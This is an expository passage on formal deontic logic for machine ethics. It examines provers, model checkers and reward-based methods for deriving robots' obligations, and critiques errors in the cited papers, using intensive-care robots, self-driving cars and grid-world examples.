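A robot that acts only on proofs needs an exact statement of what to prove. In SDL, p is permitted if ¬p is not obligatory, and the counterpart for an agent i is ¬⊙i¬φ. If the agent has finitely many actions, this formula is true when φ holds on at least one history in one of its optimal actions. In Case 2 of the street example, braking is R's only optimal action, and H stays put on one of its two histories. The formula therefore permits R to see to it that H stays put, which R cannot do. A better formula is ¬⊙i¬[i]φ, which is true when at least one optimal action guarantees φ. If φ describes exactly one action, as *brake* does, both formulas are true if and only if that action is optimal.

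### From an ethical code to a proof

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello brought deontic stit logic into machine ethics. In their 2005 symposium paper, they encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system in which people write proofs and a computer checks each step. Their 2006 paper proposed that robots perform only actions that are provably permissible in a logic people have selected. The method has four steps:

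1. People choose an ethical code, which may combine several theories. A hospital could use utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and non-utilitarian rules for mercy killing.
2. Logicians translate the code into formulas.
3. They add general truths, such as that "later than" is transitive, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan.
4. A prover looks for a proof that the proposed action is permissible. If it cannot settle the question, the robot suspends its action and people take over, using the prover interactively.

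Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still misbehave later. They also want proofs that overseers can follow, so they use natural deduction, in which one makes a supposition, derives something from it and then discharges it. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, whose output few people can read.

### Two robots in intensive care

The 2006 paper illustrates the method with two robots on a night shift. R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end the first patient's life support so that five other people can have organs (*terminate*). R2 could delay the second patient's drug to save the hospital money (*delay*). Bringsjord and colleagues grade the four outcomes with symbols instead of numbers, so as not to suggest a utilitarian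 scale:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 maintains life support** | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

The prover has to determine whether the best outcome follows from each of four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is a common-sense code for R2, and O\* extends it to R1.

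| Code | Duties | Outcomes left open if the robots comply | Is +!! provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | ⊙R1 *terminate* | −! or −!! | no |
| O | ⊙R2 ¬*delay* | +!! or −! | no |
| J\* | ⊙R1 *terminate*, ⊙R2 *delay* | −!! | no |
| O\* | ⊙R1 ¬*terminate*, ⊙R2 ¬*delay* | +!! | yes |

"No" means something different for O than for the two harsh codes. O allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it, because it contains no duty for R1. For the same reason, a prover using O can prove neither that R1 may end life support nor that it may maintain it. R1 would have to suspend its action and ask, and the patient's survival would depend on whether the life support keeps running in the meantime.

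Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that their technique will select O\*, since only O\* yields the best outcome. But people graded the outcomes and had already placed the two harmless actions together at the top, so the search only identifies the code that matches their grades.

### The robots comply by assumption

The proof for O\* is short:

1. ⊙R1 ¬*terminate* and ⊙R2 ¬*delay* (the duties in O\*)
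2. [R1]¬*terminate* and [R2]¬*delay* (the robots do what they ought to do)
3. +!! (the grade for that combination of actions)

Line 2 does not follow from line 1 in Horty's logic, where agents can break their duties. To derive line 2, the 2006 paper assumes ⊙i⊙iP → [i]P, which means that robots always meet their *stringent* obligations. In the paper's example, someone may simply be obligated to arrive at a meeting on time, but the obligation is supposedly more demanding if they are obligated to see to it that they are obligated to arrive on time.

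With the dominance ought, there is no such difference, because an agent has the same duties on every history through a moment:

- Suppose ⊙iP is true at m/h. Then it is true on every history through m, including every history in i's optimal actions. So ⊙i⊙iP is true.
- Suppose ⊙i⊙iP is true at m/h. Then ⊙iP is true on every history in i's optimal actions. With finitely many actions, at least one such history exists, and since ⊙iP does not vary between histories, it is also true at m/h.

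⊙iP and ⊙i⊙iP are therefore equivalent, so every obligation is stringent. (The equivalence also holds under Horty's general definition for infinitely many actions. If ⊙iP is false at a moment, no action there guarantees ⊙iP, so ⊙i⊙iP is false too.) The assumption amounts to ⊙iP → [i]P, which means that robots do whatever they ought to do, so the example assumes compliance and does not prove it.

Ordinary deontic stit logic allows agents to disobey. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, describe Jade, a cyclist in London who ought to ride on the left, could do so, and sees to it that she does not. Under the assumption of the 2006 paper, the robots never break a duty, so a case like Jade's is impossible and contrary-to-duty obligations have no use.

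The effect is more drastic if we add the assumption to the logic as an axiom, because the rule of necessitation then applies to it:

1. ⊙iP → [i]P (the assumption)
2. □(⊙iP → [i]P) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. □⊙iP → □[i]P (from 2, by axiom K)
4. ⊙iP → □⊙iP (duties are the same on every history)
5. ⊙iP → □P (from 3 and 4, since [i]P implies P)

Everything a robot ought to do is then settled. O\* would imply that R1 maintains life support and has no alternative. To avoid this, a modeller has to assume compliance in the actual history only.

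Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that their assumption is provable because it has the same form as a known theorem of modal logic, ◇□P → □P. That theorem reduces two operators to the second one, so its deontic counterpart is ⊙i⊙iP → ⊙iP, which is valid. But the conclusion of this formula is an obligation, not an action. Whether the robot complies depends on its control program. If the program blocks every action that lacks a proof, engineers can verify that it does so, but that check doesn't involve the ethical code.

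### Murakami's axioms

The 2006 paper relies on Yuko Murakami's work for its logic. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami 2004) simplified Horty's models and axiomatised the dominance ought. A later talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007), lists the axioms by kind: S5 axioms for □ and for each [i], the independence axiom, axioms that make ⊙i a normal deontic operator, axioms that connect the operators, and one for identity between agents. The only extra rule is necessitation for □.

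Since van Berkel and Lyon showed that the dominance ought has the same theorems as ideal worlds that meet conditions D1 to D4, we can write the deontic part with roughly one axiom for each condition:

| Axiom | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ⊙i(φ → ψ) → (⊙iφ → ⊙iψ) | Duties are closed under implications that ought to hold. | none |
| ◇⊙iφ → □⊙iφ | An agent's duties do not depend on what it is about to do. | D1 |
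| ⊙iφ → ◇[i]φ | An agent is able to do what it ought to do. | D2, with D3 and D4 |
| □φ → ⊙iφ | Whatever is settled counts as a duty. | D3 |
| ⊙iφ → ⊙i[i]φ | If φ ought to be for i, then i ought to guarantee φ. | D4 |

Murakami proved the system complete and decidable. Every formula that the axioms do not refute is true somewhere in a finite model whose only values are 0 and 1. A program can therefore decide whether a formula is valid by listing proofs and finite models side by side until it finds either a proof of the formula or a finite countermodel.

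The same axioms suffice if each agent has its own values, as Bartha wanted. This can change which duties hold in a model, but a prover for this language would use the same rules.

Murakami also concludes that ⊙i inherits the paradoxes of SDL because it is a normal modal operator. In Ross's paradox, someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it. Similarly, O\* implies that R1 ought to see to it that it maintains life support or gives the patient a lethal dose. This is harmless if R1 has to fulfil all its duties together, since maintaining life support is one of them. But a program that tried to fulfil only the disjunctive duty might choose the lethal dose.

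The same is true of permissions. If R1 is permitted to see to it that it maintains life support or gives a lethal dose, it doesn't follow that R1 is permitted to give the dose. Murakami suggests replacing stit with an operator under which an agent's choice must exactly match what the command specifies. A modeller who keeps the standard operator can get much of the benefit by asking only about sentences that describe a single action.

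### How hard the question is

Searching through all proofs and all finite models would be far too slow for a robot, so the next question is how much faster a program could be. Lyon and van Berkel cite results by Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard on stit logic without duties or tenses. In that logic, deciding whether a formula is true in some model is NP-complete for a single agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several.

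NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Modern solvers often handle large NP-complete problems, although no known method is fast on all of them. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class for solutions that may take exponential time to check. Provably, no program can solve NEXPTIME-complete problems in polynomial time. Independence contributes to the difficulty because a model needs at least one history for every combination of the agents' actions, so ten robots with two actions each need at least 1,024 histories. These results concern the worst case, and a particular hospital code may be easy.

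Operators for groups make the problem harder still. Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved that satisfiability is undecidable with three or more agents and an operator for every group. If a code for R1, R2 and a nurse refers freely to what any two of them see to together, no program can answer every question about what follows from it. Lorini distinguishes this system, group stit, from individual stit, which has operators only for single agents. He takes a middle course by adding to individual stit only an operator for all the agents at once, and Rong and Ding do the same in their decidable temporal logic. A modeller who needs to express shared duties should therefore check which groups the code has to mention.

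### A proof or a countermodel

Even a decidable logic may lack a usable prover. Until recently, most proof systems for stit consisted of axioms and modus ponens. To prove ψ by modus ponens, one has to find a formula φ such that φ and φ → ψ are both provable, and φ could be any formula. In *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics*, van Berkel and Lyon (2019) replaced these axioms with labelled sequent calculi, which allow a search backward from ψ without guessing φ.

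Lyon and van Berkel turned such a calculus into a program for the dominance ought. Given a formula, it always halts with either a proof or a countermodel. They note three gaps in the 2005 work in Athena: it did not guarantee that a search would end, did not construct explicit proofs automatically, and gave no explanation when a search failed. (The 2006 paper did recommend using a separate program to look for countermodels.)

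We can apply the method to the disputed step in the intensive-care example, ⊗R1 ¬*terminate* → [R1]¬*terminate*:

1. Suppose the formula is false at a world x. Then R1 has the duty at x but does not guarantee ¬*terminate*.
2. So the action containing x also contains a world y where R1 ends life support.
3. By D2, some world z is ideal for R1. Since R1 has the duty, R1 maintains life support at z.
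4. By D4, every world in the same action as z is ideal, so R1 maintains life support at all of them. World y must belong to a different action.

The search finds no contradiction and ends with a countermodel. In this model, R1 has two actions, only maintaining life support is ideal, and R1 does the other. An engineer who had assumed that the duty guarantees the behaviour could see from the model why that assumption is wrong.

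The search needs restrictions to ensure that it halts. The rule for independence selects one world for each agent and adds a new world that, for each agent, lies in the same action as the world selected for that agent. The program could then select the new world, add another, and continue forever. Lyon and van Berkel prevent this by never applying the rule to worlds that the rule created. This doesn't weaken the search, because for every agent, each of these worlds lies in the same action as an older world. Other rules can also keep generating worlds, so the program records which world led to which and stops extending a branch when a world repeats the relevant information of one of its ancestors. Lyon and van Berkel argue that an earlier search procedure by Sara Negri and Edi Pavlović, which has no such check, can fail to terminate.

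A modeller can also limit each agent to k actions, which can make the model more realistic but the search much longer. Under this limit, at least two of any k + 1 worlds must belong to the same action, and the program has to try every pair. Each time it applies this rule, it creates 3 branches if k is 2 and 55 if k is 10.

The program can help with three tasks. *Duty checking* determines whether an obligation follows from a list of facts and duties. *Compliance checking* determines whether a choice the agent is considering is consistent with those facts and duties. *Joint fulfilment checking* determines whether the agent can still fulfil all its duties together. Lyon and van Berkel accept that such methods may not be best for decisions that must be made quickly. The methods seem better suited to checking a code before a robot uses it, or to explaining a decision afterwards.

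### Calculating the answer in one model

A modeller who has already described the robots, their actions and the ranking of outcomes often only needs to know which duties hold in that model. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues check this with IDP, a system developed in Leuven that reasons about facts and definitions in an extension of predicate logic. Since the description is complete and finite, IDP can evaluate a formula in polynomial time.

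They aim to combine utilitarian and rule-based ethics. The modeller supplies two rankings of the outcomes, chooses one as primary, and uses the other to break ties. They apply this to R1 and R2. The utility of an outcome is the average of one number for each robot, and the rule-based ranking places outcomes with less harm higher. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Outcome | Average utility | Rank by rules | Combined rank, rules first |
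|---|---|---|---|
| R1 maintains life support, R2 gives the drug | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1 maintains life support, R2 delays | 1 | 2 (tied) | 2 |
| R1 ends life support, R2 gives the drug | 0.5 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| R1 ends life support, R2 delays | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

The combined ranking matches the one in the 2006 paper. Baniasadi and colleagues conclude that R1 ought to maintain life support and R2 ought to give the drug. The first conclusion follows from their definition, under which one action is better than another if all its outcomes are at least as good as all the other's and some are better. Maintaining life support leads to the outcomes ranked 1 and 2, and ending it leads to those ranked 3 and 4.

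The second conclusion does not follow. Giving the drug leads to rank 1 or 3, and delaying it leads to rank 2 or 4. Since rank 3 is worse than rank 2, neither action is better by the printed definition, and R2 has no duty to give the drug. Horty's definition avoids the problem by comparing the actions separately for each thing R1 might do. Giving the drug is better both if R1 maintains life support (1 against 2) and if R1 ends it (3 against 4), so giving the drug dominates delaying it.

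If utility comes first, the dominance ought reverses both duties. Ending life support adds half a point whatever R2 does, and delaying the drug adds a whole point whatever R1 does, so R1 ought to end life support and R2 ought to delay the drug. Baniasadi and colleagues accept that the verdicts are completely sensitive to the rankings, and leave the choice of ranking to the user. In another of their cases, a care robot hears a fire alarm just when an elderly woman needs her medicine. Depending on the ranking, it either gives her the medicine first or calls the fire brigade first.

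### Stit in a general-purpose prover

Developing a special prover for each logic is a lot of work, especially while researchers are still changing the logics. A general-purpose prover is an alternative. Meder (2018), in *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, translates Lorini's temporal stit logic into higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as things. Each stit formula becomes a property of worlds. For example, [i]φ becomes the property a world w has if φ holds at every world in the same action of agent i as w. After defining the operators and stating the conditions on the relations, Meder can use the tools of the established proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Sledgehammer sends a statement to several automatic provers, and Nitpick searches for countermodels.

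This makes it easy to experiment with a logic's assumptions. Lorini's models must meet seven conditions. The seventh is that no world lies in the future of another world at the same moment. Meder reports a model that meets the first six conditions but violates the seventh, so the seventh is not redundant. Other researchers have used the same technique to check Alan Gewirth's argument for a basic moral principle. However, higher-order logic is undecidable, so the tools may find neither a proof nor a countermodel.

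Meder uses stit only to describe what agents do. The duties come from *input/output logic*, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed. The modeller writes a list of norms, each pairing a condition with what is obligatory under it, and the logic derives the duties that apply to the given facts without using ideal worlds or values. This suits a legal code, which already comes as a list.

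The modeller still has to decide how much reasoning to allow. Suppose one norm requires a record of every dose if R1 is on duty, and another requires the same if R2 is on duty. The modeller knows only that one of them is on duty. The simplest input/output system, out₁, does not derive a duty to keep the record, because neither condition is known to be met. The next, out₂, derives it by reasoning by cases. Meder applies both systems to stit formulas, so whether a duty can be proved in Isabelle depends on the choice of system as well as on the norms.

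### Faster provers and wrong premises

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues worried that proofs in such expressive logics would take too long. They estimated that a code, its general truths and the facts of its setting would total at most about four million formulas, and hoped that provers would keep getting faster. In November 2026, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a 17-million-line proof that a mathematician had found with an AI system. NEXPTIME-complete problems are still just as hard in the worst case, but for a code like O\*, finding and checking proofs is no longer the main obstacle. Writing the right premises is harder, because a checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from them.

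The printed IDP program contains an error that can lead to a wrong result even though every step of the calculation is correct. In the text of the paper, R1 gets 1 point if it ends life support while R2 gives the drug, and 0 if neither patient is harmed. The program swaps these two numbers. The swap changes nothing when the rules come first, but when utility comes first it removes R1's duty to end life support under the dominance ought, because ending it is now worse if R2 gives the drug and better if R2 delays.

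More serious mistakes can look like sound ethical rules. The 2006 paper formalises Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. In the formula, for any robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that ¬p. If a pedestrian across town may be struck by a car that R1 cannot stop, the formula gives R1 a duty to prevent the accident. Ought implies ability in Horty's logic, so it follows that R1 can prevent the accident. The premises are then inconsistent, and a prover can derive from them that any action is permitted.

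Limiting the duty to injuries that the robot can prevent does not always remove the inconsistency. If two patients stop breathing and R1 can save either but not both, the limited formula gives R1 a duty to save each patient. Because ⊙i is a normal operator, R1 then has a duty to save both, which it cannot do, so the premises are still inconsistent. The modeller has to state which patient takes priority, or that R1 need only save one, and Asimov's law contains neither rule.

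If the modeller replaces the quantifiers with a finite list of cases, a program like Lyon and van Berkel's can detect these contradictions. Before asking whether any action is permitted, an engineer can run the program on the premises, and it will return either a model of them or a proof that none exists. A cruel code will pass this test if it is consistent, as J\* is, and a prover can correctly derive from J\* that R1 is permitted to end its patient's life support.

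## Checking a machine's obligations against a model of its behaviour

A prover derives duties from a written set of rules. An engineer with a finished controller may have no such rules, and may want to know which duties follow from the controller's own goals. For this purpose, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, developed the first model checker for the dominance ought. The engineer supplies a finite model of the machine and a formula expressing a duty, and the program determines whether the machine has that duty. Whether the machine fulfils it is a separate question, since a car can have a duty to yield and not yield.

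### From a finite automaton to a tree

The model is a *stit automaton*. It has finitely many states, each labelled with the basic sentences true there. It also specifies the actions available in each state and the states each action can lead to. An action may have several possible results, but different actions in one state never lead to the same next state. Each transition has a numerical weight, and an accumulation function combines the weights along an endless path into a single value.

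The street example needs four states. R starts in "approaching". Braking leads to "stopped", while swerving leads to "past" or "collision", depending on H. Each of those three states leads only to itself. The automaton unfolds into a tree in the same way as a transition system in CTL*. Each available action becomes a choice cell, and each infinite path becomes a history whose value is accumulated from the path's weights. Because the tree is infinite, the program works on the automaton instead.

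A machine's duties depend on the choice of accumulation function. If each weight is the time left before a possible collision, an engineer can value a history by its minimum weight, its long-run average, or a discounted sum in which later weights count for less. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that with the average or the discounted sum, a machine's duties in a state do not depend on how it got there. With the minimum, earlier events can change the duties. Once a car has come within half a second of a collision, no continuation can raise the history's value above half a second, so the car no longer has a duty to stay two seconds clear. The program does not account for this effect because it treats the current state as the start of a new tree.

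### Finding the optimal actions

To decide whether ⊙iφ holds in a state, the program takes four steps:

1. For each available action, it builds a copy of the automaton that has to begin with that action and afterwards behaves as before.
2. It computes the best and the worst value of any history in each copy.
3. It discards an action if its best value is lower than the worst value of some other action. The remaining actions count as optimal.
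4. For each optimal action, it uses an ordinary CTL* model checker to test whether φ holds on every history in the copy. If φ passes for all of them, the machine has the duty.

The content φ can be a CTL* formula, or a statement that the agent does or does not deliberatively see to it that such a formula holds. The running time is of the order of 2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|), where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ the largest number of transitions out of any state, c the running time of step 2, and |φ| the length of the formula. For a fixed σ, the running time of step 4 grows linearly with the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. Conditional obligations are harder to check, because the program unrolls the automaton as far ahead as the condition reaches. With three transitions out of every state and a condition about the next ten steps, there are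 59,049 partial histories.

Step 3 is cruder than Horty's definition, as the street example shows:

| Values | Braking is worth | Swerving is worth | Duty to brake by Horty's definition | Duty to brake by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 8 | 0 or 10 | no | no |
| Case 2 | 8 | 0 or 8 | yes | no |
| H may stumble | 5 or 8 | 0 or 7 | yes | no |

In the last row, the program misses the duty because it compares ranges of values, which overlap, instead of comparing values state by state. In Case 2, it keeps swerving as an option because the best value of swerving is equal to the value of braking, not lower. This departs from the paper's own definition of dominance, and handling ties more carefully would correct it.

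The program discards only actions that Horty would also discard, so every duty it confirms is genuine. But it can miss duties. Since an action is permitted when there is no duty to the contrary, a missed duty can lead the program to wrongly certify an action as permitted, as it would for the swerve in the last two rows.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also study whether a duty persists over time. A car that ought to see to it that φ holds at the next moment may no longer have a duty to see to φ when that moment arrives, because it may have acted badly in between. If the car acts optimally now, the duty persists, but it is empty because the optimal action has already settled φ.

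### Formalising rules for self-driving cars

Their main case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division. It consists of rules that are supposed to eliminate accidents if every car follows them. They formalised four of the six for a car, C:

| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit someone from behind. | C ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead. |
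| 2. Do not cut in recklessly. | C ought to see to it that any cut-in is not reckless. |
| 3. Right-of-way is given, not taken. | C ought to see to it that it proceeds only if granted the right-of-way, and the cars together ought to grant it to someone. |
| 4. Be careful where visibility is limited. | none (too vague) |
| 5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. | none (too vague) |
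| 6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap. | If C wants to change lanes, it is permitted not to drive defensively. |

Even the first rule requires a choice of formulation. The version in the table lapses once a collision is inevitable, because ought implies ability. Alternatively, C ought to refrain from *guaranteeing* a collision. This duty never lapses, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that C can fulfil it even when no single action can rule out collisions over a long journey. But a car that follows much too closely also fulfils it, as long as the driver ahead might not brake. A code that forbade only guaranteed harm permitted the swerve on h4 for the same reason.

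The sixth rule is so loosely worded that it can be read in two ways. In their 2020 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read it as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap, and a year later they read it as a permission. A car that always waits for a perfect gap breaks the rule only on the first reading.

The third rule led to an unwelcome consequence. In its first version, C ought to see to it that either C does not proceed or everyone else has given way. If C is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, the first alternative is impossible, so C ought to see to it that everyone else gives way, which it cannot control. The version in the table was meant to avoid this, but "if C is not granted the right-of-way, it does not proceed" is logically equivalent to "C is granted the right-of-way or does not proceed", so the sliding car again has a duty to be granted the right-of-way. A model checker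 avoids the problem with either version because it finds that the duty has lapsed, but a prover that takes the rule as a fixed premise does not.

The other unwelcome consequence is that, on Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's reading, RSS allows C to see to an accident between other cars. C might contribute to one by braking repeatedly, so that the car behind brakes too and a third car runs into it. They read RSS, which does not hold C responsible for such an accident, as allowing C to refrain from refraining from seeing to it, which is the same as seeing to it.

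RSS seems too lenient here, but the derivation does little to show it. In stit logic, C sees to the accident only if it happens whatever the other drivers do, and the third driver could usually have stopped in time. The formula therefore excludes most of what people would call facilitating an accident. Canavotto's but-for test, or a bound on the probability of an accident, would match the complaint more closely.

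### What the checker found on the highway

The program's test case was a model of a published controller that lets a car merge onto and leave a highway. If every car uses this controller, no collisions occur. In the model, however, almost every state can lead to a collision because another driver may be reckless. The experiment produced yes-or-no verdicts, and the paper gives no running times.

The program found that C has no duty to avoid collisions, even at the next step, except in the state where it has given up merging. No action of C's can guarantee that nobody will run into it. The conditional duty "given that there is never a collision, C ought to see to it that there is never a collision" also failed, although it sounds like a tautology. The condition limits which histories the program compares, but the chosen action must still guarantee safety on all its histories, including those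 where the condition is false.

Under the paper's permission formula, ¬⊙i¬φ, these verdicts imply that C is permitted to collide, because C has no duty never to collide. The paper does not draw this conclusion. It explains permission as being able to ensure something without violating any obligation, but only the stronger formula, ¬⊙i¬[i]φ, expresses that.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that a collision can follow from only one state, where C is about to merge. It happens if C refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. They checked this state with two sets of weights:

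| Formula, where C is about to merge | Original model | Changed model, yielding weighted heavily | Changed model, not yielding also optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ought to avoid a collision at the next step | no | yes | no |
| C may refrain from driving defensively | yes (trivially) | no | yes |
| C may deliberately drive non-defensively | no | no | yes |

Giving yielding a heavier weight produces the desired duty. But the same set of weights must determine both duties and permissions, and similar weights that favour courteous driving can remove the permission an ambulance had in the original model to leave the highway early.

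### Decision processes as trees

On a road where other drivers can always cause a crash, a duty to make a crash improbable is more realistic than a duty to guarantee safety, but it needs a model with probabilities. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) translates Markov decision processes into stit trees. It unfolds each process into a tree in the same way as a stit automaton, except that the tree also keeps the transition probabilities. The value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

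With these values, the earlier formula for the quality of an action K at a moment m becomes

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′)),

where R(m′) is the reward for reaching m′ and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount. This is Richard Bellman's equation, which defines optimal action in reinforcement learning. Horty's values belong to whole histories and Bellman's equation looks only forward, but they rank the actions at a moment identically. All histories through m share the rewards collected before m, and the discount for reaching m multiplies all their later rewards by the same positive factor.

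In the paper's example, one action leads to outcomes worth 10 or 5 with equal probability, so its quality is 7.5. The other leads to a second choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 6.8 on average, so its quality is 7. The first action is optimal, so the agent ought to see to it that the outcome worth 10 has a probability of at least 0.5, but it has no duty to see to it that this outcome occurs.

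The content of each such duty is a formula of PCTL, a temporal logic with probability bounds. For example, P≥0.9(¬*hazard* U *goal*) means that with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches the goal without first entering a hazard. The 2022 program finds the optimal first actions and passes the formula to PRISM, an existing model checker for probabilistic systems. The program fixes only the first action, so the bound must hold whatever the robot does later. Makarova and Abbas (June 2025) instead test the formula on the assumption that the robot follows an optimal policy throughout.

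### Improving a policy under a duty

The drone that had to avoid a playground needed the best-rewarded policy that fulfils a stated duty. Makarova and Abbas give an algorithm for finding such policies. It modifies policy improvement, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

1. Start with a policy that fulfils the duty.
2. In one state, compute for each action the probability of fulfilling the duty if the robot takes that action once and then returns to its present policy.
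3. Keep the actions for which this probability reaches the required threshold.
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest expected reward, if that improves the policy.
5. Repeat for the other states until nothing changes.

They tested it on an environment with four states and another with six, in which a robot moves around a grid. Both are small enough to find the best policy by trying every possible one.

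| States | Duty | Highest possible value | Value the algorithm reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | reach state 3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| 4 | reach state 2 without passing state 3, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| 6 | reach state 2, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| 6 | reach the second goal without passing the hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a lower value |

In the six-state environment, the algorithm got stuck at policies that no single change could improve. In the third row it reached only a third of the possible value. Occasional random choices can get it past these policies, but for the last duty even the best setting, which chose randomly 40% of the time, found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

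Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that, without random choices, the final policy always fulfils the duty. The proof has a gap because step 2 uses the probabilities of the old policy. Suppose R earns a point for every second in its charging bay and nothing at the hospital. It ought to reach the hospital with probability at least 0.9. Its present policy is to drive there, which always succeeds. If R waits one second and then returns to this policy, it is still certain to reach the hospital, so waiting passes the test. Waiting also earns more, so the algorithm makes it the policy, and R waits forever. The algorithm never switches back because driving would lower the reward. The algorithm could close the gap by recomputing the probability for the whole changed policy before accepting it.

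### When the reward is wrong

In the model-checking papers, a machine's duties are whatever its highest-valued behaviour guarantees. A badly chosen reward therefore produces bad duties, and the program still confirms that the machine has them. In the highway example, changing the weights removed the duty to avoid a collision and permitted C to drive aggressively, and both results were correct for the new weights.

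Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that a reward function always contains ethical and social values, and that checking makes them explicit. In their example, the designer of a nurse robot confirms that the robot ought to help a patient eventually, then is surprised to find that it also ought to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4. The designer can then correct the reward function.

This is a good defence of the method as a way to debug rewards, but it implies that "obligation" here means "what the reward favours". Nobody thinks the nurse robot has a moral duty to speed away, and certifying that a robot "meets all its obligations" would mislead anyone who did not know how the term was defined.

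The reply also assumes that the designer will find the right formula. Even among short formulas, there can be more than 100,000 valid obligations, most of them trivial. The 2022 paper therefore adds a search program that learns from a person's ratings which obligations that person finds interesting. Four graduate students tried it on a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They gave the program's final suggestions an average of 66 points out of 100, compared with 13 for randomly chosen valid obligations. This suggests that the search works, but the students rated how interesting the obligations were and did not look for planted faults. A test of the reply would give people a subtly wrong reward and measure how often they noticed. Even then, they could find only faults that the model's basic sentences can express. For example, if none of those sentences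 mentions privacy, the obligations cannot show that the reward favours violating it.

A trained robot may also fall short of the optimum, in which case its duties do not describe its behaviour. An engineer can learn what it will do by checking the PCTL formula directly on its policy, without any deontic operator. Using both checks helps locate a fault. If the robot ought to avoid the hazard but its policy does not, the fault lies in the training. If it has no such duty, the designers should look at the reward first.

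Constrained policy improvement avoids the objection in its original form, because people write the duty themselves and a bad mission reward cannot change it. But the duty then no longer comes from a value function. Makarova and Abbas raise a difficulty for the implicit value function that is supposed to underlie it. Other researchers have proved that some formulas of linear temporal logic correspond to no step-by-step reward, and the same may be true of PCTL. One would then have to value whole histories by a criterion that itself needs a logical formula, so the value function would presuppose the duty it was supposed to explain. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this seems to make such a function unnecessary. The relational ought, which needs no numbers, is a more natural fit for a duty that people stipulate.

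A machine can also learn its duties from people. Scheutz and Little have a reinforcement learner infer from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in which states. The learner must then take the obligatory actions, which also leaves it less to explore. Its duties therefore depend on the experts rather than on the reward. If every expert passes a table on the left, the demonstrations alone do not show whether passing on the left is a duty or a habit.

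### How far the experiments go

Makarova and Abbas's tests each took less than 0.16 seconds on a laptop, but they are little guide to how the method performs on larger systems. Comparing the algorithm's result with the best policy soon becomes impractical as systems grow, since 20 states with four actions each already allow about a trillion policies. Checking a given duty scales better, because the amount of computation in step 4 is proportional to the size of the automaton. But the automaton grows quickly with the number of agents it represents, and ten cars with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

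The methods also need a complete list of states, transitions and rewards, with probabilities for a decision process. A robot that learns by trial and error usually starts without such a list, and a robot that sees through a camera has far too many possible inputs to list. An engineer would have to check a small abstract model instead, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did with the highway controller. The verdicts would apply to the real robot only as far as its actions and their results match those in the model, and establishing that requires measurements on the road.

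## Does building on established logics make the framework non-arbitrary?

An engineer who certifies a robot with these tools may have to tell a regulator why anyone should accept their definition of a duty. The engineer could argue that they did not invent the definition, because the logics behind it are old, well understood and widely used.

Researchers who reuse a logic usually give more modest reasons. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced Horty's temporal language with CTL\*, they noted that CTL\* is common in model checking and called the difference immaterial for their purposes. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, reuse existing reasoning software so that they can combine and vary logics easily. A defender of the whole framework could go further and claim that reuse keeps it from being arbitrary. The argument might run as follows (this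 is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any of these authors):

1. Logicians developed the framework's parts (branching time, stit and deontic logic) for purposes other than machine ethics.
2. They have proved the main properties of these parts, such as soundness and completeness.
3. The parts have survived decades of criticism.
4. If the parts of a framework meet these three conditions, its users did not choose them to obtain a favoured moral verdict.
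5. A framework is arbitrary only if its users chose it to obtain a favoured moral verdict.
6. So the framework is not arbitrary.

Premise 5 covers only one of the things people mean by "arbitrary":

- A choice is *rigged* if someone made it to get a verdict they already favoured.
- A choice is *underdetermined* if another choice has equally good support and leads to a different verdict.
- A choice is *idle* if no verdict depends on it. Multiplying every value in the street example by ten is idle under all the rules for "ought" discussed so far.

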